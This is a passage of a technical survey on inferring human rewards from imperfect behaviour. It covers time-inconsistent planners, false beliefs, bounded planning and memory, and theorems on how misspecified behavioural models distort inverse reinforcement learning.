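An observer using a standard method would get her preferences wrong. If the observer assumes exact optimality and a discount factor of 0.9 per minute, her choice of a donut now over a meal in two minutes implies that the donut is worth at least 0.9² = 81% as much as the meal, when the true figure is 60%. An observer who assumes no discounting would conclude that she likes the donut at least as much as the meal, and a Boltzmann observer would grow more confident of this if she bought one every evening. An app that used this reward to order for her half an hour ahead would choose the donut. She would choose the meal that far ahead, because its discounted value is 10/33 = 0.30, against 6/31 = 0.19 for the donut.

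The planner also has to specify whether she foresees the temptation, which separates the naive planner from the sophisticated one. Evans and colleagues express both with one formula for the score of an action:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + the expected value of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

Here U is the undiscounted reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the next action. When the demonstrator acts, d is 0, because delay is measured from the present. The naive planner predicts a′ using a delay of d + 1, as if she would evaluate rewards then as she does now. The sophisticated planner predicts a′ using a delay of 0, the delay she will actually use.

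This foresight can change the route. Suppose a six-minute detour avoids the donut shop. A sophisticated walker knows that the short road will end in a donut, which scores 1.5 when she sets out. The meal, worth 10, scores 10/7 = 1.43 by the detour, so she goes for the donut. If the meal were worth 12, it would score 1.71 by the detour, and she would go that way. If it were worth 20, it would score 6.67 at the door of the donut shop, still more than the donut, so she could take the short road and walk past. An observer who sees her take the detour and knows how she plans can therefore infer that the meal is worth between 10.5 and 18.

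### Inferring the bias and the preference together

The observer usually doesn't know whether the demonstrator is naive, sophisticated or free of the bias. Evans and colleagues describe a demonstrator by five unknowns: its rewards, its beliefs, the strength k of its discounting, its noise level, and which of these three types it is. They give each unknown a uniform prior over a limited range, then apply Bayes' rule to a grid of combinations to get a joint distribution over preferences and biases.

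A small version of this calculation uses the same walker. Suppose she booked a table before leaving home and then bought the donut. The observer considers three explanations and starts by treating them as equally likely. Booking and buying are separate choices that follow the exponential formula with a noise parameter of 1. The naive walker applies the formula to the scores in the table above, and a patient walker, who doesn't discount at all, applies it to the plain rewards.

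| Explanation | Chance of booking | Chance of buying the donut | Probability, given the donut alone | Probability, given both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive; meal worth 10, donut 6 | 54% | 94% | 48% | 93% |
| Patient; meal worth 6, donut 10 | 2% | 98% | 51% | 3% |
| Patient; meal worth 10, donut 6 | 98% | 2% | 1% | 3% |

Buying the donut could mean that she prefers the meal but gave in to temptation, or that she prefers the donut and is patient. The booking shows which is true. An observer using a standard method considers only explanations in which she is patient, so she prefers either the donut or the meal. After seeing only the purchase, the observer would be 98% sure that she prefers the donut. After also seeing the booking, it would consider the two preferences equally likely and treat one of her two choices as a mistake.

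In a scenario from Evans and colleagues, Alice takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian cafe but goes into a donut shop on the way, although another branch was closer to where she started. Their model infers that she is either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donut shop, because she headed for it, but not by enough to resist going in.

The model handles false beliefs in a similar way. The planner assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule when the demonstrator sees something new. Beth reaches the same cafe by a longer route that avoids the donut shop. She may be sophisticated, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop on that route without knowing that it was closed. The model keeps both explanations and tracks how they depend on each other. Her route suggests that she likes noodles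 if she thought the noodle shop was open, but it is no evidence about whether she likes them if she knew it was closed.

Alice and Beth are fictional and have no true preferences to check, so Evans and colleagues compared their model's inferences with human judgements. In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's or Beth's route, after two earlier episodes that suggested a liking for the cafe. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it. In the second, 31 people saw Alice's route and 40 saw Beth's, without the earlier episodes, and wrote their own explanations. The three leading explanations for each route were the same for the model and the participants. In both cases, false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation, which explains the routes only if the rewards fall within a narrow range.

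In the third experiment, 50 people saw one person choose the donut shop twice and the cafe once, by the long route. The model gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the cafe, and 54% of the participants thought so. The reported margin of error is 7 percentage points, so the participants may have been evenly divided. Still, they clearly didn't just count visits, which would have favoured the donut shop two to one. Agreement with human judgement is a limited test, since people can be wrong about each other in the same way. Evans and colleagues called finding a better standard a priority.

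### Acting well on a wrong model of the world

Alice was wrong about a fact, whether a shop was open, but people can also be wrong about how their actions affect the world. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) modelled demonstrators who plan almost optimally but with the wrong transition probabilities. For example, a driver who underestimates how far a car slides on ice brakes too late. The model keeps the soft Bellman equations but replaces the true probabilities p(s′ | s, a) with the ones the demonstrator expects, T(s′ | s, a).

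The observer can't learn T by recording what happens after each action, because what happens depends on p. Only the demonstrator's choices carry information about T. Reddy and colleagues therefore start with tasks whose rewards the observer knows. They fit one set of action values Q for each task and a single T for all of them, by minimising

−log(probability of the observed actions) + (ρ/2) × (squared errors in the soft Bellman equations)

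The first term makes the action values fit the demonstrator's choices. The second, with a weight set by ρ, forces those values to follow from the known rewards and T. For a new task with an unknown reward, the observer then runs the standard maximum causal entropy method with T in the planner.

The observer needs to see the person attempt more than one known task. If there is only one target, the observer can explain any behaviour by supposing that the person expects every action to lead straight there. Several targets rule out this explanation because the same T must account for the attempts to reach all of them.

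Reddy and colleagues tested the method on a simulated user in a 7-by-7 grid whose controls were scrambled, so that pressing "left" might move the user down. The standard method couldn't learn the reward from these demonstrations, but it learned accurate rewards once it used the fitted T. Inferring the reward and the beliefs together worked better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. That fits the impossibility theorem, since the tasks with known rewards supply information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

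Reddy and colleagues also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player tries to land a spacecraft between two flags. Judging by the fitted model, people played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. A software assistant used this model to work out where the player meant each key press to take the craft, and then chose the action that would actually take it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. This doesn't prove that the players had false beliefs, because someone who understands the physics perfectly but reacts slowly would also play in a way that suits a slower game. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the true dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the true one is too demanding.

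*What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) doesn't use tasks with known rewards. Instead, a person rates a robot's behaviour, and the robot infers both the person's reward and what the person believes the robot can do. In the paper's example, a robot vacuum cleaner skips the living room because it gets stuck on hardwood. An owner who doesn't know this may give it a low rating even though it did the best it could. The method puts priors on the reward and on the believed transition probabilities, and assumes that a rating reflects how closely the robot's actions match what the owner expected. In a simulation and a user study, it recovered the true preferences, while methods that assumed the person's beliefs were correct could infer the opposite preferences. Separating preferences from beliefs depends on those priors and on the assumed link between expectations and ratings.

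### Limits on planning, memory and attention

A chess player may know the rules, want to win, and still lose because they can't look far enough ahead. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) infers both an agent's reward and how much it plans. In one of the paper's examples, a person in a maze walks to an orange star when the route is easy to find, but settles for a blue star when the route to the orange one is harder to find, even though it isn't any longer. A Boltzmann model can't explain the difference, because its predictions depend only on what each option is worth and not on how hard that is to work out.

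Their model averages over the possible budgets:

P(a | s) = Σ P(b) π(a | s; r, b)

where π(a | s; r, b) is the probability that someone with reward r chooses action a after b steps of planning. They use planning procedures that can stop at any point and return their best answer so far, so one long run produces the answers for all the shorter budgets along the way.

In simulated mazes with five exits, where the agents looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead, this model predicted 44% of moves correctly, against 20% for a Boltzmann model. It also recovered the budgets almost perfectly. However, the simulated agents followed exactly the model that Jacob and colleagues were fitting. On human data the advantage was tiny. In chess, their model predicted 44.2% of moves, against 43.8% for the best existing alternative when both took the player's strength into account. The inferred budgets are more interesting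 than the accuracy, since they rose with the player's strength, the opponent's strength and the time allowed per game. Jacob and colleagues fixed the goal of winning in advance, so the chess study provides little evidence on whether budgets help an observer infer an unknown reward.

A demonstrator's limits can also arise outside planning. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) divides a demonstrator into a decision policy, which turns beliefs into actions, and a recognition policy, which turns observations into beliefs. The framework allows for faults in either, such as short-sighted planning in the decision policy or forgetting in the recognition policy.

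Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, studied forgetting in a simulated T-shaped maze. The user must look into a room at the bottom of the T to see which object is there, then walk to the arm that contains the same object. At every step, each remembered sighting disappears with probability θ. With θ = 0.4, a single sighting has about a 22% chance (0.6³) of surviving three steps. The best policy is therefore to look several times, because each sighting is a separate memory that might survive. With θ = 0.7, the user walks away, forgets and goes back to check. With θ = 1, looking is pointless, and the user guesses. An observer who assumed perfect memory might conclude from the trips back that the user liked being in the room.

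The observer has to infer θ, which stays fixed, while also tracking what the user remembers, which keeps changing. Zhu and colleagues do this with a nested particle filter. A particle is one weighted guess. An outer set of particles holds guesses about θ, and each of these has its own inner set of guesses about the user's current memories. After every action, the filter takes four steps:

1. It updates each guessed memory with the latest observation and makes it forget at random, at the rate given by its θ.
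2. It calculates what a user with that memory would believe.
3. It calculates how likely a user with those beliefs would be to take the observed action.
4. It multiplies the weight of the guess by that probability.

Guesses at θ that predict the user's actions badly soon lose nearly all their weight. Across 11 values of θ, with five random seeds for each, the average error in the estimate of θ fell by 90% within 45 steps and was 0.0087 after 100 steps. Zhu and colleagues also trained an assistant that used these estimates. It rarely intervened when users had good memories, reminded moderately forgetful users of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful users where to go.

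The conditions were favourable because the true θ was always one of the 11 candidates, and the observer knew the reward, the maze and the form of forgetting. No people took part. Inferring an unknown reward as well would be harder, because a user might return to a room out of forgetfulness or because they like it there.

People also plan without much of what is in front of them. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who forms a simplified picture of the road, plans perfectly for that picture, and then drives on the real road. A picture contains some of the objects in the scene, and the probability that the driver uses it grows exponentially with

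(value of the resulting driving) − (number of objects in the picture) + (bias)

The bias depends on the kinds of objects included. In the paper's example, someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look out for ice, while someone from southern California may ignore it. The observer has to infer these biases from the driving.

Banerjee and colleagues first simulated 1,000 drivers on a small grid, with 125 trajectories each. They recovered the biases about ice and traffic cones well, but the bias about parked cars less well. The penalty was 100 points for hitting a parked car and only 10 for hitting a cone, so even a driver inclined to ignore parked cars usually had good reason to notice them. The bias therefore had little effect on the driving, which gave the observer little evidence to infer it from.

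They also checked whether standard inverse reinforcement learning could explain the same behaviour through the reward. They simulated a driver who tended to overlook ice, then gave the standard method the true reward and let it adjust bonuses for driving on ice, the noise and the discount factor. No setting reproduced the behaviour. The driver had crossed two particular ice patches about equally often, but the fitted policy largely avoided one of them, was much noisier, and sometimes missed the goal. The bonuses failed to match the driver's behaviour because they create a reason to steer towards ice, which a driver who overlooks it doesn't have.

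For a more realistic test, Banerjee and colleagues used 10 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic, in which cars had to react to each other, for instance by merging or changing lanes. A trained driving network controlled one car, while the others followed their recorded paths. The network could see only one other vehicle at a time, and three biases, based on the vehicles' directions and possible collisions, affected which one it saw. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 215 drivers with different biases and recovered the biases reliably from 80 trajectories each, or about 12 minutes of driving. The observer again knew the reward, so both of these 2025 studies solve only part of the problem Evans and colleagues posed, which was to infer the bias and the reward together.

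The situation also affects what an observer can learn. In a town with one restaurant and no donut shop, an observer would learn nothing about anyone's self-control. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) selects test environments by how much they are expected to reduce the observer's uncertainty. Simulated demonstrators paid to reveal numbers in a branching tree before choosing a path through it, and the observer inferred how far ahead they planned and how many numbers they could remember. No single tree was best for every purpose.

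### Why a known bias can reveal more than optimal behaviour

The work described so far treats bias as an obstacle to remove. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that many biased demonstrators reveal more about their reward than a perfectly rational one does, assuming that the observer knows exactly how the demonstrator plans. They had expected the perfectly rational demonstrator to reveal the most.

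In the walker example, suppose that the donut is worth 6 and that the observer wants to know whether the meal is worth 8, 12 or 20. A patient walker books a table and eats the meal in all three cases, so the observer can't tell from her behaviour which value is correct. A naive walker with k = 1 behaves differently in each case. If the meal is worth 8, it scores 1.33 at the start against 1.5 for the donut, so she doesn't book. If it is worth 12, she books a table and then buys the donut. If it is worth 20, she books and keeps the booking. Her biased behaviour depends on how much better one option is than the other, while optimal behaviour here depends only on which is better.

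Chan and colleagues measure this effect by mutual information:

I(R; π) = H(R) − H(R | π)

H(R) is the observer's uncertainty about the reward before seeing the policy, and H(R | π) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the three meal values are equally likely, the naive walker's policy provides ln 3 ≈ 1.10 nats of information, the most possible, and the patient walker's provides none. They proved that such extreme cases exist in MDPs of any size.

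They proved a similar result for Boltzmann rationality, with one state and two actions. If A is always better than B, a rational demonstrator always picks A, whatever the gap. A Boltzmann demonstrator, the standard noisy model, sometimes picks B by mistake, and the frequency of these mistakes reveals how much better A is when β is known.

To see how common this is, Chan and colleagues simulated eight types of bias in 20 random MDPs, each with 64 possible rewards. The biases included short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control over chance events. When each bias was set to the strength that most helped inference, seven of the eight types allowed better inference from 30 observed steps than rational behaviour did. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses. Extreme strengths often made inference worse. For example, a walker with a very large k would buy the donut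 whatever the meal was worth, so an observer could not infer the meal's value from that choice.

They found the same effect in a driving simulator, where a car had to merge into traffic and the observer considered four possible rewards. A car that planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so its behaviour provided only 0.004 units of information about its reward, out of a maximum of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. A car that planned only three steps ahead drove off the road to overtake if its reward put enough weight on speed, and merged normally otherwise. It drove worse, but its mistakes revealed how much it valued speed, and its behaviour provided 0.696 units, about as much as the answer to one yes-or-no question.

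All of this depends on knowing the bias, and an observer that assumes the wrong one can do worse than if it had learned nothing. Chan and colleagues found that knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was often enough to do better than assuming Boltzmann noise. But the observer needs a precise model to learn more than it would from a rational demonstrator. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, so that the robot would know the bias in advance, but they haven't tested this with people.

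## What happens when the assumed model of behaviour is wrong

Nobody knows exactly how people plan, so every model of human behaviour is misspecified, meaning it differs from the process that produces the behaviour. If small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward, better psychology will steadily improve the inferences. But if a small error can make the inferred reward completely wrong, there may be no realistic model that is good enough. Researchers have argued for both conclusions, and they differ mostly in which rewards they treat as possible.

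### A definition of robustness

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a behavioural model as a function from rewards to policies. The observer assumes the function f, but the demonstrator follows a different function g. With unlimited data, the observer sees the policy g(R*) exactly, where R* is the true reward. It then picks a reward R′ that explains this policy under its own model, so that f(R′) = g(R*). The model f is robust to misspecification with g if every such R′ is close enough to R*, whatever R* is.

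The definition also requires the model f to give acceptable answers when it is correct. And g must never produce a policy that f rules out, because an algorithm might do anything with data that is impossible under its model.

R′ can be "close enough" to R* by two standards. The weaker standard requires them to have the same optimal policies, so a machine that fully maximises R′ does what is best under R*. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when the machine can't find the best policy and has to choose between imperfect ones.

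Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when three kinds of change can turn one into the other. The first two are potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number. The third moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. For example, if a street leads to the bridge or the market with equal probability, a reward of 2 for the bridge and 0 for the market is worth the same as 1 for each.

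They also prove a lemma that many of the later results rely on. If f gives acceptable answers when it is correct, then f is robust to g if and only if the demonstrator behaves as f predicts for some harmlessly altered version of its reward. The observer then infers this altered reward.

### What each standard model tolerates

| Assumed model | Errors it tolerates if the optimal policies must match | Errors it tolerates if the whole ordering must match |
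|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | None | None, and it fails even when the model is correct |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, as long as the demonstrator's most frequent actions are the optimal ones | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong α |

Exact optimality is the most fragile assumption about behaviour. An observer who assumes it looks only at which actions the demonstrator ever takes, and each pattern of actions corresponds to exactly one group of rewards with the same optimal policies. If the demonstrator departs from the pattern for its reward, even by one rare slip, the observer therefore infers the wrong group. The observer can't recover the full ordering of policies even from a perfect demonstrator, because a finite number of patterns can't distinguish an infinite number of orderings.

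An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality treats the demonstrator's most frequent action in each state as the best one. The observer therefore finds the right optimal policies whenever those actions are optimal, regardless of how often the demonstrator takes each of the other actions. The theorem also requires the demonstrator to take every action occasionally, though Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to work without this condition. The observer can learn the right policies from a person who is careful in some states and careless in others, but not from someone whose bias usually leads them to the wrong action, such as the naive walker, who prefers the meal but buys the donut 94% of the time.

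If the whole ordering must match, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β, which rescales the inferred reward without changing the ordering. Rescaling can't correct for a β that varies from state to state.

Maximum causal entropy is also robust to a wrong α, for the same reason. Skalse and Abate place it between the other two models because a maximum-entropy demonstrator can favour an action that isn't optimal. Suppose street A ends the trip with a reward of 1, while street B leads to a junction with four roads, each ending the trip with a reward of 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.9, B is worth 0.81, so A is better. But with α = 1, the junction has a soft value of 0.9 + ln 4, about 2.29, which makes B worth 2.06 to this demonstrator, and it takes B 74% of the time. An observer using the Boltzmann model, which researchers often treat as interchangeable with maximum causal entropy, would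 wrongly conclude that B is better.

### A discount factor that is wrong by 0.01

None of the three models tolerates any error in the discount factor, and a small example shows why. A cyclist can ride straight to work or ride to the bridge first. She likes the view, so riding to the bridge has a reward of 1 and everything else has 0. Her β is 1 and her discount factor is 0.90. Under the Boltzmann formula, she rides to the bridge 73% of the time.

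The observer knows her β but assumes a discount factor of 0.91. From the 73%, it correctly infers that the bridge route is worth 1 more to her than the direct road. Many rewards give that difference at a discount factor of 0.91, and the table shows two.

| Reward | Direct to work | Home to bridge | Bridge to work | Advantage of the bridge route at 0.91 | Advantage at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
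| True | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Also fits the data | 0 | −181 | 200 | 1 | −1 |

The second reward is the first plus a large amount of potential shaping. Shaping cancels out only at the discount factor used to construct it. At a discount factor of 0.90, it leaves a remainder of 200 × 0.01 = 2, which is enough to reverse the cyclist's preference. A smaller error in the discount factor would have the same effect if the amount of shaping were larger.

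If a machine learned the second reward and also planned with 0.91, the two errors would cancel and it would take the bridge. They would cancel only in an unchanged environment, where the machine could have copied the cyclist instead.

Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if shaping doesn't change a model's predictions, the model is not robust to any error in the discount factor, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. They find this surprising because researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. The result also matters for human data, because published estimates of how fast people discount the future vary widely.

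A similar theorem covers the transition probabilities. Suppose an observer believes a floor is slippery, so that steering right moves a robot right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, but the robot actually always goes where it steers. The demonstrator earns 1 for any move to the right and −1 for any move to the left. A second reward gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery floor, steering right earns an average of 1 under both rewards, so the observer can't tell them apart. On the real floor, steering right earns −1 under the second reward. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state and action rules out this example, but shaping also uses the transition probabilities, so a large enough amount of shaping can cause the same problem.

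These theorems describe the worst case, and one bad reward is enough to make a model fail. An algorithm biased towards small rewards would never select −181 and 200. Skalse and Abate note that prior knowledge can also help. If the observer knows that only one transition carries any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal, and the impossibility result no longer applies. They also point to an algorithm that Viano and colleagues designed in 2021 to be less sensitive to wrong transition probabilities.

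### How large the error can get

The 2023 theorems only classify rewards as equivalent or not, so they can't distinguish small errors from severe ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure the distance between two rewards. They remove the effects of shaping and of moving reward between outcomes, scale both rewards to the same size, and take half of the remaining difference. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. A small distance guarantees that a policy that maximises one reward loses little under the other, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

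By this measure, if there is any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one. This is because nearly opposite rewards can produce identical behaviour, and any reward the observer picks will be about 0.5 or more from at least one of them.

Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the policy can be just as harmful, for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward. If a demonstrator picks A over B 50.1% of the time, the Boltzmann model implies a slight preference for A. If that rate fell to 49.9%, it would imply a slight preference for B, and the distance between the two inferred rewards would be 1, the maximum. Requiring all rewards to have the same overall size doesn't help, because adding a large constant to the rewards for both A and B makes them larger without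 strengthening the preference.

This second result is less serious than the large distance suggests. With β = 1, the demonstrator in the example prefers A by only 0.004, so it loses almost nothing if an observer gets the sign wrong. The distance is large because it measures this loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, which is just as small. The result is also compatible with Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli's proof that small errors in the transition probabilities barely change the feasible reward set. They measured numerical differences between rewards, and two rewards with nearly equal numbers can rank policies in opposite orders, as in this example. The sign matters more if the demonstrator is very noisy, because at β = 0.001, choosing A 50.1% of the time implies a preference of 4.

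### A more hopeful bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They describe the reward by a list of parameters θ and measure the observer's error by the squared difference between the inferred and true parameters. They measure the error in the behavioural model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of

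log(true probability of the action / probability under the assumed model)

over the actions that the demonstrator takes. It is zero when the model is exactly right.

Hong and colleagues first show that when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, an almost perfect model of the demonstrator can still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and the reward depends on a parameter θ. High actions are more rewarding when θ is near 1, and low actions are more rewarding when it is near 0. The observer sees a single action at 1 and infers that θ is near 1. But θ is actually near 0, and the demonstrator greatly overrates a tiny interval that happens to contain the observed action. Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice, because someone would have to design the bias around the data.

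Their main theorem rules out such cases with two assumptions. The first is that the data determine the true parameters uniquely. The second, strong log-concavity, says that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × (divergence between the true policy and the model)

so a better model guarantees a tighter limit on the error.

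With plentiful data, the bound follows from a short argument. At the true parameters, the observer's model fits the data worse than the demonstrator's own policy does, by an amount equal to the divergence. No parameters can fit better than that policy, so the observer's chosen parameters fit better than the true ones by at most the divergence. The observer chooses the parameters with the best fit, and the curvature means that any others fit worse by at least c/2 times their squared distance from that choice. The squared distance between the chosen and true parameters is therefore at most 2/c times the divergence.

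For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (error in γ) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

where γ and γ′ are the true and assumed values. They derive a similar limit for wrong transition probabilities. Both are proportional to the error, but they are loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, the formula gives 8.9. A model could give every action the demonstrator takes about one seven-thousandth of its real probability and still meet that limit.

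The experiments are more encouraging than the formula. In three gridworlds, the observer had to infer the reward for reaching a goal. The path to it ran past lava traps, and a nearer stopping place had a known reward of 1. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated how often their moves would go astray, while others were short-sighted. In Lunar Lander, the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad from demonstrators who misjudged the effect of their engines or hadn't finished learning the game. In every case, small differences between the demonstrator and the model led to small errors in the inferred reward.

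Hong and colleagues also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, who often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these players and used it as the true human. They then gave the observer a series of models that mixed this policy with a near-optimal one. The error in the inferred pad position shrank as the human policy's share of the mixture grew. This is an easy test, because each model in the series moves straight towards the truth. A psychologist who improves a model of people by fixing one bias at a time can't be sure that each fix will do the same.

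### What separates the two conclusions

The most important difference is that strong log-concavity rules out ambiguity. If two rewards produced the same policy, strong log-concavity would make every action more probable under the reward halfway between them, which is impossible because the probabilities must add up to 1. So the two rewards in the cyclist's table can't both be candidates. Hong and colleagues set ambiguity aside as a separate issue from misspecification, but in Skalse and Abate's theorems the two together cause the damage. Shaping, for example, does harm only when the observer's discount factor is wrong, even if only slightly.

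The experiments avoid ambiguity in the same way, because the observer infers only one number, either the value of a goal or the position of a pad. The rest of the reward is known, so the observer cannot infer a −181 that offsets a 200.

A limit on the size of rewards can also limit the effect of an error in the assumed model. If no reward in the cyclist's problem could be larger than 10, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor could shift the comparison by at most 0.1, so only preferences weaker than 0.1 could flip. Hong and colleagues assume such a limit, while Skalse and Abate's theorems allow rewards of any size.

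The two groups also measure error differently. Skalse and Abate object that the numerical difference between two rewards can be huge when the rewards are equivalent, as with a reward and ten times that reward, and tiny when they are opposites. They also object that log-concavity is hard to interpret, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish when to expect it. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample, a 3-by-3 grid in which going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. Even when the assumption holds, c can be very small. For a single Boltzmann choice between A and B with β = 1, the factor 2/c is about 19 if the reward gap is at most 2, and about 300 if the gap can reach 5.

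Both sets of theorems are correct, but they apply to different tasks. An engineer who knows the form of the reward and needs only a few numbers, each with a visible effect on behaviour, can expect a better behavioural model to improve the estimates. An observer trying to learn everything a person values can't write down such a short list, and Skalse and Abate's warning matters more for that task. Their theorems don't establish how often a bad inference would happen, which depends on the algorithm and on which rewards people have.

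### Why overestimating β does more harm

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues found that the observer's choice of β mattered a great deal, even though the ordering theorem allows any β. Simulated people in a gridworld gave five pieces of feedback, each a demonstration, a comparison between two paths, or a decision about when to stop a robot. The observer used this feedback to weigh 1,000 candidate rewards, and Ghosal and colleagues measured the regret from maximising the average inferred reward. Regret was far higher than with the correct β when people were much noisier than the observer assumed, but the mistake did much less harm when they were more careful than it assumed.

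The asymmetry arises because an observer who assumes a high β reads too much into each choice. Suppose the observer starts out 90% sure that a person prefers A to B by 1, and gives a 10% chance to the reverse. The person does prefer A but has a β of 1, so they pick B by mistake 27% of the time, and they happen to do so on the first try.

| Assumed β | Probability that the person prefers A, after one mistaken choice of B |
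|---|---|
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 1 (correct) | 77% |
| 5 | 6% |

An observer that assumes β = 5 expects almost no mistakes, so a single mistake overturns its earlier conclusions, whereas assuming β = 0.2 only makes it learn slowly. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the probability the observer assigns to a suboptimal choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward remains among the best explanations whatever β the observer assumes.

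This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns an observer who already knows the whole policy. Out of 100 choices, about 73 would be for A and 27 for B, and under any of the three values the observer would conclude that the person prefers A. Five pieces of feedback are too few for the mistakes to average out.

Lack of data may not be the whole explanation, however. A wrong β is harmless in the theorem because the observer can rescale the reward to compensate, but a fixed list of 1,000 candidates may not include the rescaled version. Ghosal and colleagues also compute the probability of demonstrations from soft values, with an entropy bonus whose weight doesn't change with β. This formula matches neither the Boltzmann model nor maximum causal entropy as Skalse and Abate define them, so their theorems don't cover it. Some of the harm from a wrong β in demonstrations might therefore remain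 even with unlimited data.

Fitting β to a person's earlier feedback on known rewards removed most of the harm when the person was Boltzmann-rational. It also helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or fixated on the most intense moment of an experience, though the observer still did much worse than one that knew the bias. It didn't help with people who overestimated their chances of a good outcome. In the most short-sighted cases, the fitted model predicted behaviour almost perfectly but still couldn't identify the reward, because many other rewards predicted it equally well. A study with seven people gave similar results. Fitting β helped with demonstrations, which Ghosal and colleagues had made difficult with slippery controls, but made little difference to comparisons, where people rarely made mistakes.

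### Letting β depend on the likelihood of bias

A single β treats all of a person's choices as equally reliable. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary it from one choice to the next. They work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training language models in which people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses with high rewards. The standard formula gives the probability that a person prefers response 1 as

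logistic(β(r₁ − r₂))

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and β is usually the same for every comparison. Horter and colleagues replace it with

β = logistic(k(t − D))

D is the estimated probability that a cognitive bias influenced the choice, t is a threshold, and k sets how sharply β falls once D passes the threshold. A second language model estimates D by judging the response that the person chose. In a well-known puzzle, most people say that Linda, a former student activist, is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That answer gets a low β because it can't be right. The correct answer to the same question gets a high β, whereas a method that rated only the question would have discounted both answers.

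Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions designed to provoke biases, one with 205 questions and the other with 30,000. They generated the preferences themselves rather than collecting them from people, pairing an unbiased answer with a biased one and, by default, labelling the biased one as preferred three times out of four. Language models trained with the varying β chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without it, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

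The correction works only if the judge separates biased from unbiased choices clearly enough. If three labels favour the biased answer and one favours the unbiased answer, the reward model ranks the unbiased answer higher only if its label has more than three times the β of each of the others. With k = 10 and t = 0.5, a judge that gives D = 0.9 to the biased choices and 0.1 to the unbiased one produces a β ratio of about 55. A judge that gives 0.6 and 0.4 produces a ratio of only 2.7, so the biased answer still ranks higher.

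The judge also decides which choices count as mistakes, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be inferred from behaviour. Relying on the judge is fairly safe for probability puzzles with a correct answer, but much less safe for questions of taste or value, where it might treat an unusual preference as a bias and give it almost no weight. Because β now differs between comparisons, the theorem showing that a wrong β can be tolerated no longer covers the judge's errors.

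## Using demonstrators who are known to be imperfect

An observer often knows that a demonstrator is imperfect without knowing how. A racing team may be sure that its test driver is at most two seconds a lap slower than its professional driver, without knowing where on the track the time is lost. A suboptimality bound expresses this kind of knowledge as an upper limit on how much value the demonstrator loses compared with optimal behaviour. Instead of modelling the demonstrator's mistakes, the observer keeps every reward under which the loss stays within the limit. This avoids the errors that come from assuming the wrong bias, but someone has to supply the limit.

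### One optimal demonstrator and several weaker ones

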